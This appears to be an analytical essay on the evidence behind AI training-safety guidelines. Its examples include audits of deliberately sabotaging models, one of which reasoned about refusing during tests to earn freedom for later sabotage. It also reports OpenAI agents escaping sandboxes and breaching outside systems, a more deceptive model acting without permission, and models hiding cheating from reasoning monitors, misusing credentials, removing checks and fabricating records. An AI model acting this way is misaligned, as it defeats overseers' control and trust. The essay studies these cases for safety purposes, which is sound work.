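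It also helps to know what to look for. Anthropic researchers once trained a model to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting biases in the system that scored it. Red-teamers who could only observe the model's behaviour did not expose the goal. The researchers found an internal pattern related to the goal, but they already knew what the goal was, and Anthropic is unsure whether the pattern would have helped auditors who did not.

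A more direct way to test a model's motives is to change what it believes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run right, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Moving the coin would have exposed the mistake. The paper applies the same idea to language models by instilling contrasting beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that cares about the task should behave much the same under either belief, while one that wants the reward will change its behaviour to match the belief. Apollo Research summarises the result as showing that production RL increases reward-seeking. If this holds up, ordinary training can make a model's aims worse while its visible misbehaviour declines.

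### Auditing known saboteurs

A developer can learn how much to trust a clean audit by auditing models that it has deliberately made misaligned. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two benign versions for comparison. An automated agent then produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher who didn't know which model was which had two hours to decide which were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly and gave each saboteur a probability above 97% of being one.

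Catching three out of three saboteurs is a good result, but the sample is small. The 95% upper bound on the audit's miss rate for such saboteurs is about 63%. If the audit caught thirty out of thirty, the bound would fall to about 10%.

The audit also depended heavily on the human researcher. The automated agent's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two correctly, but those transcripts were hard to spot among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. A safety case that reports only average alignment scores could hide a saboteur in the same way, so reviewers should also ask to see the worst-scoring transcripts.

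The study's main limitation is that these saboteurs had no training in concealment. Even so, one saboteur's private reasoning raised the possibility that an unauthorised request was a test, in which case refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. The model then refused, and only its written reasoning made the refusal informative. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that future experiments use saboteurs that hide their aims, recognise tests or do their damage subtly. Until someone runs those experiments, a developer can claim only that its audit would probably catch a careless saboteur.

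### GPT-6.1 Astra

Alignment tests have changed at least one major decision. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more deceptive, and wasn't always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It would also proceed with a task without asking permission, sometimes using external tools even if that might be unsafe.

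OpenAI could make this decision without knowing how often the model would deceive real users. Running two models through the same tests cancels out many of the tests' flaws, provided that both models are about equally likely to recognise them as tests. Apollo often compares models in this way too. In July it found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison. However, small declines between releases can go unnoticed and add up. A noisy test could easily miss a release that was 20% worse than the one before, but ten such releases in a row would leave the model about six times as bad as the original.

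A pass by one of the model's successors will be harder to interpret. OpenAI hopes to do more RL on the same base model and develop future GPT-6 models from it. If a misaligned model passes the tests 10% of the time, and each round of retraining leaves it just as misaligned but gives it a fresh chance of passing, the probability that at least one version has passed after ten rounds is 65%. A pass that would have been strong evidence on the first attempt would then be weak evidence. Apollo Research wants developers to record every such intervention, including what they saw and what they changed, because a long series of reasonable repairs can amount to training against the tests. A developer could also keep some tests out of the repair work and run them once, on the version it intends to release.

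## Why the evidence is thin

OpenAI could use tests kept out of the repair work to check whether one successor to GPT-6.1 Astra had improved, but finding out whether the September guidelines work requires comparing training runs done with and without a guideline. Few such comparisons are public.

### Support for seven guidelines

The table grades the published support for seven of the guidelines. "Experiment" means researchers changed one part of training and measured the effect. "Incident" means one or a few real events, or a replay of one, without a comparison case. "Borrowed" means the case for the practice rests on its use in other fields.

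| Guideline | Published support | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Review training data and graders | Models rewarded for cheating became misaligned in other ways | Experiment, but only on the danger |
| Keep reasoning traces from automated graders | A model penalised for writing about cheating learned to hide it | Experiment |
| Red-team with frontier checkpoints | OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws, which it then fixed | Incident |
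| Monitor live with high recall | An alert within 15 minutes in September, and a replay of the July attack | Incident |
| Pause automatically | The stop that OpenAI expected in September did not happen | Incident, unfavourable |
| Keep tamper-proof records | Banks and other industries keep records that nobody can alter | Borrowed |
| Commission a dissent report | Intelligence agencies and others appoint formal critics | Borrowed |

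The guideline on reasoning traces has the best support because an experiment tested the practice itself. In 2025 OpenAI researchers penalised a model during training when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under enough of this pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Graders later saw the reasoning by accident in some of the RL training of OpenAI's recent models. OpenAI published evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with the analysis ("CoT" is chain of thought). OpenAI still expects enough pressure to do damage and has kept its policy. The two results are compatible if the harm depends on the amount of pressure, but they don't establish how much is safe.

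Experiments, including the one that produced Hacker-Opus, support the premise behind data review that rewarding cheating is dangerous. They didn't measure how many exploitable tasks a review removes.

Red-teaming and monitoring have been useful at least once. But no second team tested the same sandbox with ordinary methods, so it is unclear whether the checkpoints found flaws that people would have missed. Diario TI also points out that the replay of the July attack was OpenAI's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has been published.

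According to 卜, a dissent report must give its author's independent assessment of the risk, not just a list of objections, and the training team must respond. Requiring a response addresses a real failure. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* that, months before the July attack, two employees warned top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep the release on time.

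In that case, an accurate warning failed to change a decision, and we don't know whether a formal report would have changed it. The report's value also depends on whether its author feels free to write it. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) covers three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn, including two who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The researchers say OpenAI's stated reasons were pretexts and that the firings had a chilling effect on their former colleagues. OpenAI says the researchers mishandled sensitive information. Whoever is right, a colleague assigned to write the next dissent report will probably have the dismissals in mind.

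Research on audit trails in banking, or on appointed critics in committees, could well support the two guidelines graded "borrowed." A reviewer would still need a reason to think the results hold for AI training, where, for example, the model itself may have a motive to alter the records.

### Untested practices and failed ones

A weak grade usually means only that nobody has published a test of the practice, not that the practice doesn't work. How much this should worry a reviewer depends on how likely it is that somebody ran a test without publishing it.

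The absence of published results is only weak evidence that a practice fails if it was probably never tested. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that dissent reports are useless, and a developer that ran a trial would publish a success 90% of the time but a failure only 30% of the time. If the reviewer knows that the developer ran a trial but sees no results, the probability that the reports are useless rises to 75%, because silence is seven times as likely if they are useless (70% against 10%). If there was only a 5% chance that anyone ran a trial, the probability rises to about 31%. These figures are invented, but the second case is surely closer to the truth for most of the guidelines. Developers could make silence more informative by announcing their trials before they run them, as drug companies have to.

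Failures can also reveal little about how well a safeguard works. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in the evaluations where the July attack began, so the attack is evidence about the absence of monitoring rather than its effectiveness. The September case is evidence of a safeguard failing, because OpenAI had set up an automatic stop that didn't work when needed. But it concerns only one installation, and a working stop might have ended the run within minutes.

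### Few runs, millions of rollouts

A frontier RL run is so expensive that each developer has completed only a few. A single run produces millions of rollouts, but they share a starting checkpoint, a dataset and a set of graders. They can give a very precise estimate of how that run went without showing how the next one will go.

Take three invented runs in which the model tried to leave its sandbox in 1, 3 and 20 of every 10,000 rollouts, with so many rollouts that each rate is practically exact. If the logarithms of such rates follow a bell curve from run to run, a 95% prediction interval for the next run is

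$$\bar{y} \pm t_{k-1}\, s\,\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{k}}$$

Here k is the number of past runs, ȳ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms of the rates, and t is a multiplier from statistical tables that is very large when k is small. With these three runs, the interval for the fourth goes from about one attempt in 5 million rollouts to nearly three in every four. More rollouts in the old runs would not narrow it. Ten past runs with the same mean and standard deviation would narrow it to between one attempt in 93,000 rollouts and about one in 70, which is still wide but starts to be useful.

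The large number of rollouts therefore helps support claims about a run in progress, but hardly helps with claims about a training method. For claims about a method, the better reply is that developers can study small models cheaply. A developer could train ten small models, five on reviewed data and five on unreviewed data, to test the first guideline in the table directly. OpenAI used its own version of this approach in the smaller runs that Help Net Security reported in August.

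Small runs are good for finding causes that operate at every model size, and rewarded cheating may well be one, but they rarely reveal behaviour that needs a skill the small models lack. None of the OpenAI models that gave up on the GitHub submission escaped, so extrapolating from them would have predicted no escapes for the model that later escaped.

### Results that expire

Even a large body of results would become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* states that evidence that gave confidence in one generation "may no longer be sufficient for the next". One reason is that a simulated office that passes as real to one model may contain inconsistencies that its successor can detect. InfoCom reports that OpenAI also found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow.

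Some evidence goes out of date faster than other evidence, so this argument can be taken too far. A result that depends on the absence of a network connection should hold for many model generations, but a result that depends on the model not finding a flaw may fail with the next one. Developers can measure how fast their evidence goes out of date if, before each new model, they write down what the old results predict for it and later compare that with what they observe. Four or five generations of predictions would give a rough error rate for applying alignment results to later models. This is not technically difficult, but the record takes years to build, and a sudden jump in capability could still make it unreliable.

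### No direct measure of alignment

Containment failures can be counted because something either crossed the boundary or didn't, but alignment has no comparable event to count. OpenAI describes alignment as how far one can trust a model to behave as intended in every situation it might meet. Nobody can test every situation, so the company relies on proxies.

Evidence for alignment and containment claims comes from three main methods, each with a different weakness. Fixed test sets allow comparisons between models but cover mostly known problems. Monitoring models during real work covers more, but the monitor may miss things, and the workload changes from month to month. Auditor agents are AI models that use a lot of computing power to search for ways to make another model misbehave. They can find rare failures, but it is hard to tell from their results how often those failures would happen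 in ordinary use.

Observation also gives less evidence about alignment when a run is well protected. OpenAI notes that safeguards which block an action limit what it can learn about how the model would have behaved without them. If a monitor stops a model at its first suspicious command, the developer can't see whether the model would have gone on to steal a password or turned back on its own.

A developer also cannot assume which way a test is biased. In one OpenAI study, models with a strong tendency to think about being tested respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, although one would expect such models to behave better in tests. What a model thinks the test is about may partly explain this.

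A proxy can still be useful without being a direct measure. Doctors treat lower blood pressure as a sign of lower stroke risk because trials counted strokes too. The same OpenAI study provides modest evidence of this kind, since models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in production. That supports using scores to compare models, but not to estimate how often a model misbehaves. For the most serious kinds of misbehaviour, there are hardly any outcomes to check the proxy against.

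### Pooling near misses

Data on outcomes is scarce because serious incidents are rare and most known ones are recent. Frenkel and colleagues count a dozen or so incidents in which OpenAI's systems breached organisations or tried to, and add that Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed escapes by their own systems. A dozen incidents involving different models and safeguards are too few to show which safeguard would have prevented them.

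Aviation and other industries compensate for the rarity of accidents by collecting reports of near misses, which are much more common. AI developers could pool their own reports, and the October federal practices now provide a shared definition of a near miss. Pooling would help answer some questions more than others.

Suppose the whole industry records 4 serious incidents and 400 near misses in a year. The 4 incidents are compatible with an underlying rate of about 1 to 10 a year, and the 400 near misses with a rate of roughly 360 to 440. If developers adopt automatic pauses and near misses fall to 300, the drop is very unlikely to be chance, whereas a fall from 4 serious incidents to 3 easily could be. Pooling can therefore help test a guideline, provided most near misses are separate events and not caused by a few persistent agents.

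Counting near misses helps much less with estimating the absolute risk. To convert near misses into expected incidents, a developer needs to know what share of them become serious, and it can estimate that share only from the same 4 incidents. The share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.6%, so the risk estimate is about as uncertain as it was without the near misses.

Better detection also distorts the trend in reported near misses. If monitors go from catching half of 800 near misses to catching 80%, the count rises from 400 to 640 with no change in the models. The developers who invest most in monitoring would appear to be getting worse, which gives them a reason not to share their numbers. They could correct for part of this by planting known cases to measure the share their monitors catch, then dividing the count by that share.

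### Evidence that stays with the developer

Most of the relevant data never leaves the company that produced it. InfoCom reports that OpenAI published perplexity figures for successive models but calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Invited reviewers also face restrictions. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share from its pilot review. Anthropic gave METR "employee-like access" but excluded categories such as model architectures because of the risk of leaks.

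Developers have fair reasons to withhold some of this information, since some of it would help competitors and some would help attackers or other models. A full account of how an agent escaped a sandbox could serve as instructions for escaping the next one. Developers are also giving selected outsiders more access. Under the agreements quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI's assessors can get model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what an evaluation needs.

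This access can improve the evidence for a particular claim about OpenAI's models. It adds less to the evidence the whole field can use, because other developers can't build on a result whose details are confidential. But much of the evidence the field needs could be published without revealing sensitive details. For example, a company could plant a hundred faulty tasks before a data review and publish how many the review caught. That number would reveal almost nothing about a model's design, and other developers would learn a good deal if five companies published it.

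The evidence is also weak because developers often evaluate their own work. For example, OpenAI itself judged how serious its new safeguards' misses were before it restored access to its long-running model. An outsider might have reached the same judgement, but OpenAI had an interest in the answer.

Self-assessment still deserves some weight, particularly when the result is unwelcome. OpenAI gained nothing obvious by revealing that graders had seen its models' reasoning, or that its next model was more deceptive than the last. A company is unlikely to invent findings like those. The problem is limited to favourable results, where an outsider can't easily tell a careful assessment from a generous one.

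Developers increasingly use their own models to grade transcripts, which lets them cover far more than people could read. This method catches some misconduct. OpenAI reports that its auditor agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. But an auditor trained much like the model it grades may apply the same standard for acceptable behavior. Having people grade a random sample of transcripts would measure some of this overlap. Exchanging graders with another developer would measure more, if the companies could agree on what each other's models may see.

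### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

Nobody knows how to fill some of these gaps, while others remain because nobody has done the work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) draws this distinction across the field. The paper, published in February by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reviews the literature on each stage of risk management: planning, identifying risks, analysing them, deciding which are acceptable, and reducing them. Most existing AI standards predate models that can do a wide range of tasks and were written for narrower systems.

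Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems into three classes. In the first, there is no scientific or technical consensus. In the second, AI safety practice conflicts with or challenges established risk management. In the third, people agree on a suitable method, but organisations implement it badly or not at all.

The gap in address filtering that let an agent out on 20 September would belong in the third class, since nobody disputes that a sealed cluster should have no open route to the internet. The accidental exposure of reasoning traces also belongs there, because OpenAI already had a policy against it. Whether good behaviour in tests carries over to a more capable model is a question for the first class. A company can fix the filtering gap and the trace exposure before its next run if it spends enough on engineering, but no amount of spending guarantees that it will answer the question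 about test behaviour by a given date.

The review offers no solutions, and not every author necessarily endorses everything in it. It warns against judging the health of an area by counting its open problems, because an area with few may be one that nobody has explored well enough to find more. It also leaves out recording and reporting, to keep the paper manageable, so it doesn't show whether tamper-proof transcripts are a solved problem.

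Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies. These frameworks set out how a company will find and control catastrophic risks. The researchers used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0% (the document doesn't mention the subject) to 100%. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%.

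They also calculated what they call the peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it copied the best existing answer to every criterion. It was 51%, and the differences between subjects are more interesting than the total.

| Subject | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and their verification | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
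| Analysis and evaluation: how much risk, and how much is too much | 17% | 28% |

For most governance questions, at least one company has already written down a fairly good answer, but the typical company hasn't adopted it. Seven of the twelve companies, for instance, scored zero on internal audit. In risk analysis, even the best answers combined score only 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, while analysis of frontier AI risk may need methods still being developed. This closely matches the Oxford distinction between poor implementation and missing consensus. It also suggests that companies could quickly adopt dissent reports and vetoes if they wanted to, but could not quickly produce good estimates of a training run's risk.

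The scores measure written commitments, and a company's practices may be better or worse than what it has written. A careless company with a detailed document can therefore outscore a careful one with a short document. Wording also matters under the 65 criteria, where "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas another index, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20% because it also covered what the companies do beyond these documents.

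The scores in SaferAI's study don't measure quality. A company can earn credit for defining a danger threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or for hiring auditors who lack the expertise to find anything. The scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42, which came third, write the document it was scored on. SaferAI discloses this and publishes its reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism. Some of the documents have since changed. Anthropic, for example, replaced its policy in February 2026, after the assessment period had closed.

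A company's score, whether 18% or a hypothetical 90%, is therefore not evidence of whether its safeguards work. But the low scores partly explain why evidence is scarce. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without giving a measurable condition. A company that hasn't said what result would be unacceptable can run many tests without learning whether it has met its own standard.

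## How much evidence is enough to start or continue a run

A company can set itself a standard by comparing what it would gain from a run with what a failure would cost. Let B be the benefit of the run, L the loss if it fails, and p the probability of failure. On average the run is then worth B − pL, which is positive only if

$$p<\frac{B}{L}$$

This is the break-even rule. If a failure also wiped out the benefit, the limit would be B/(B + L), but the two limits are almost equal when the loss is much larger than the benefit.

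For example, if starting now would gain 1 unit and a failure would lose 1,000, the developer should start only if the chance of failure is below 0.1%. If the worst failure would lose only 10 units, a 10% chance of it would be tolerable. The size of the loss depends largely on whether people can undo the harm. An agent that deletes a research database sets the company back a day if there is a backup, but nobody can recall stolen model weights. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it made "instantaneous or irremediable" harm one of five criteria for tracking a dangerous capability.

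The rule compares starting with not starting at all, but a developer can usually wait instead. Suppose p is 0.05%, half the limit, so that starting now is worth 0.5 units on average. If two more weeks of red-teaming would remove 90% of the risk but the delay would reduce the benefit by 0.1 units, waiting is worth 0.85 units. The developer should then wait, even though the run already meets the limit. If the delay would reduce the benefit by 0.6 units, perhaps because a competitor was about to release a similar model, starting now would be better.

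OpenAI has given no figure for the cost of its own delays. In August it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it did estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Its framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That phrase includes no number, so an outsider can't work out what limit an OpenAI run would have to meet.

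The developer collects most of the benefit, while outsiders can bear much of the loss. In the hypothetical case, a company that would bear a tenth of the loss and counted only that share would set its risk limit at 1% instead of 0.1%.

### Three thousand rehearsals

To compare evidence with the limit, the developer needs trials of whatever could fail, such as the 3,000 successful rehearsals of an emergency stop in the earlier example. Suppose the run will need the stop exactly once, and the loss of 1,000 units occurs if it fails. If the rehearsals are independent, the upper bound on the chance of failure is 0.1%, which just meets the limit.

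If staff rehearsed 30 kinds of job 100 times each, and results within a kind were as correlated as in the earlier pilot, the 3,000 rehearsals would provide about as much evidence as 59 independent ones. The bound would then be about 5%, fifty times the limit. That would justify starting only if the loss from a failure were no more than 20 units.

The 95% bound is stricter than the break-even rule requires. After n successes, someone with no prior opinion about the stop would put its chance of failing next time at 1/(n + 2), which reaches 0.1% after 998 rehearsals. Requiring 3,000 adds a safety factor of about three, which seems reasonable when the developer runs the tests and wants to start the run. The clustered rehearsals don't meet even the looser standard, since 59 independent successes leave about a 1.6% chance of failure.

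Both calculations assume that the argument they are part of is sound. If an unsound argument led to the loss one time in ten, no number of rehearsals would be enough to meet the limit unless reviewers were more than 99% sure that the argument was sound.

### Who has to prove what

Usually nobody trusts the estimate of p, so the break-even rule doesn't settle whether to start or continue a run. The decision then depends on who has to produce the evidence.

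One position is that the developer must show that a run is safe before starting it, much as *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposes. The argument for this is that allowing a dangerous run is much worse than holding back a safe one. The invented example assigns them losses of 1,000 units and 1 unit. The developer also controls the tests, and requiring evidence before a run gives it a reason to look for that evidence. But the evidence may be impossible to obtain, in which case an honest developer would never start and a less careful one would start anyway. A developer that pauses alone may also only give its lead to a competitor. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) connects this argument with Anthropic's decision in February to drop its own pledge to pause.

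The opposite rule lets a developer proceed unless somebody shows danger. Companies' safety policies come close to this for models below their danger thresholds. The policies that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares set conditions for halting development when safeguards fall short, and work continues until an evaluation triggers them. Supporters can point out that people can check and fix a specific, demonstrated danger, whereas a demand for proof of safety can go on indefinitely. The weakness is that a developer that doesn't look for danger won't find any, and even one that looks can misjudge what it sees. OpenAI's on-call staff let an evaluation continue on 27 June although its agents were misusing the package service, and two weeks later agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

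The choice between these two rules depends on the stakes. If 5 of 1,000 proposed runs would end in failure, a lenient rule might stop 3 of those 5 and none of the safe runs. A strict rule might stop all 5, but also half of the safe runs, because their developers can't prove they are safe.

| Cost of one failure | Net result of the lenient rule | Net result of the strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | a gain of about 800 | a gain of about 500 |
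| 1,000 units | a loss of about 1,000 | a gain of about 500 |

The two rules do equally well when a failure causes a loss of about 250 units. Applying the same burden of proof to every training run would therefore be a mistake, and the lenient rule is reasonable for small runs with weak models.

A third approach is to proceed in small steps and use each step to gather evidence for the next. A major advantage is that this can provide evidence about later checkpoints, which don't exist before the run. But splitting a run into steps does not by itself relax the standard. If the invented run has 20 equal steps, each gains 0.05 units while a failure still loses 1,000, so the limit for each step is 0.005%, which would take 60,000 clean trials to show. Stepwise training helps when the early steps can do less damage. If a weak checkpoint in a sealed cluster could cause a loss of at most 50 units,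 the limit for that step would be 0.1% again.

Critics of the stepwise approach can argue that it creates the exposure it is meant to study. The July incident supports them. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found evidence that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack, and in one run the agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment. Later models can also use what earlier agents leave behind. In a separate test, another internal model found signing keys left by earlier agents and used them to create an administrator credential. A developer can reduce this problem by rebuilding the environment between steps and discarding any checkpoint that has learned to attack. These measures don't help with irreversible harm, so even the first step needs some evidence in advance,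 mainly about containment.

### The run that OpenAI held in August

OpenAI's first halt combined elements of all three positions. After the July incident, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited form of code execution, then decided workload by workload what could resume. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

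OpenAI applied the strict rule on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Nobody had shown that Astra had reached the Critical level, but the company could not rule it out, so the stricter requirements applied. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff whose runs did not comply would have to wait "as long as it takes to get there", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

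OpenAI came closer to the stepwise approach with the largest run. On 18 August the run was on hold while OpenAI gathered evidence of alignment from smaller runs, and safety and alignment work moved to the new environments first. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August and disclosed this on 1 September.

OpenAI gave a different reason for restarting the run than for holding it. In September it wrote that it had restarted the run "after the new safety and security requirements were put in place". These included better isolation, network controls, wider monitoring, and strengthened alignment training and thresholds. Most of these are practices, and the announcement doesn't include the thresholds, the results of the smaller runs or an estimate of the remaining risk.

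It does include test results for Astra. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the cybersecurity evaluation involved in the July incident, and turned them into honeypots, tests in which the model can attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In another test, an automatic reviewer blocked one of the model's actions, and Astra never tried to get around the block.

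A fall from 56% to zero is strong evidence that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol in such tests. It is weaker evidence about the restarted run, because the large runs OpenAI had held back were "for future versions of Astra", and further training can undo good behaviour. Later that month the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor. Whether or not that model came from the restarted run, good results for one version did not guarantee good results for the next.

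OpenAI may have had much better evidence than it published. The public record supports resuming the run under the lenient rule, which lets a developer resume once it has fixed the dangers it knows about. The record partly supports resuming under the stepwise approach, but it doesn't show that the run met the strict standard.

### Eleven days in September and October

On 20 September, 23 days after that restart, an agent in a training run reached the internet through a configuration error. The August decision may still have been right, since a sound decision can have a bad outcome and the access was limited. OpenAI had published no estimate of the chance of such an escape. If it had put the chance at 0.1%, the escape would have been strong evidence against that estimate.

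OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, then resumed RL training and internal use on 1 October, after 11 days. It announced the restart on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's evidence. In red-team tests, agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across boundaries meant to isolate them. OpenAI then patched the software, tightened the network and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

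The company also reported that it had found no trivial way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing. This is a much narrower claim than that agents can't get out, because there could still be a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would detect. A detected escape is less dangerous than a hidden one only if staff can stop it in time, and in September they had taken two and a half hours.

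If a red team has found many holes in a system, a later clean report from that team is stronger evidence, because the team has shown it can find them. But a system with that many holes probably still has some left. The most useful evidence for restarting a run would therefore be the number of new holes found in a second attack on the repaired system. The Tribune's account contains no such result, although OpenAI has continued to attack its own systems since then. According to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, the company has also made red-teaming with large amounts of computing power part of the safety cases used to decide whether training can proceed.

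The outside evidence concerned an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring system. METR and Redwood Research did their pilot review between 21 July and 11 August, before either restart. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the reviewers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a summary on 22 October.

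The second halt fits the lenient rule more closely than the first. After an escape showed a danger, OpenAI stopped, looked for the causes and similar flaws, repaired what it found and resumed. It had done the same on a smaller scale in July, when its repairs to the package service held for about a day. The October repairs followed a far more thorough search. But the decision to restart depended on how many flaws that search had missed, and the public evidence still describes only the ones OpenAI found.

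### Satisfying senior leadership

Two weeks after the second restart, the American federal agencies published their voluntary practices. The Vanguard USA reports that an operator's senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk before the operator starts or restarts a training run, an evaluation or a deployment. This practice makes somebody with authority responsible for the decision, and it covers evaluations, where the July incident began.

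It leaves the level of acceptable risk to the leaders. One executive might be satisfied with a 0.1% chance of serious harm and another with 5%, and both would comply. It also doesn't specify whose losses they should count. Executives are responsible for the company's schedule and revenue as well as its safety, so without a stated limit they may well accept more risk than people outside the company would.

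The reported wording also omits continuing a run, though it covers starting and resuming one. On 27 June, on-call staff decided whether a running evaluation should continue. If nobody stopped a run, it would never return to senior leadership for approval, however much the evidence changed. Requiring fresh approval when a defeater appears, or when a checkpoint passes a set level of capability, would close this gap.

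OpenAI already has a similar arrangement for its deployment safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The September guidelines add a veto for each of several senior leaders who review a safety case.

The vetoes help more if the leaders judge separately. If a safety case has a serious flaw and each of five leaders has a 30% chance of spotting it, the chance that at least one does is 83% if they work independently. If all five rely on the same briefing, it could be as low as 30%. A company could improve its chances of catching the flaw by having each leader read the evidence and record a judgement before they meet.

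### Limits on capability

Altman and Brockman have proposed industry-wide capability thresholds that would combine the lenient and strict rules. Under their proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, the lenient rule would in effect apply below each threshold, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing it. The UK government's earlier *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes a similar approach, in which companies set risk thresholds in advance and are prepared to pause if the safeguards are missing.

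A shared standard would answer the best objection to the strict rule, which is that a cautious developer loses its lead. OpenAI has slowed down, but it complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Infocom reports that Anthropic has slowed down too, delaying the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it described as independent of any security incidents. Without a shared standard, neither company can count on the other to slow down again.

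The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, which developers calculate from the model's prediction of each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. For a text of N tokens w₁ to w_N,

$$\log(\text{perplexity})=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

A lower log perplexity means better predictions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's uncertainty was on average equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the last model's to a choice among 2.1. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

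Comparing different developers' models is harder than comparing one company's, because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 800. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their scores are 0.80 and 1.00, a bigger gap than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the developers would still have to agree on a text that none of their models had seen in training. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Jakub Pachocki on two further problems: perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Near that lowest score, small improvements would correspond to larger gains in intelligence, so a threshold would need to be most precise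 for the most capable models.

The most serious doubt about using perplexity for RL is that it measures the base model, before RL begins. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them, nearly all of it from later stages of training. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed that progress without requiring any new safeguards. Perplexity could help decide which base models may enter a frontier RL run, but the developer would need another measure to decide when to stop.

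The safeguards a developer would have to demonstrate are also undefined. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, which makes sense because it relies heavily on monitoring during training. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Such a monitor could still miss a great deal, so the milestone should specify how much it has to catch. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that the plan does not specify what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that Pachocki has not set a first limit or a date.

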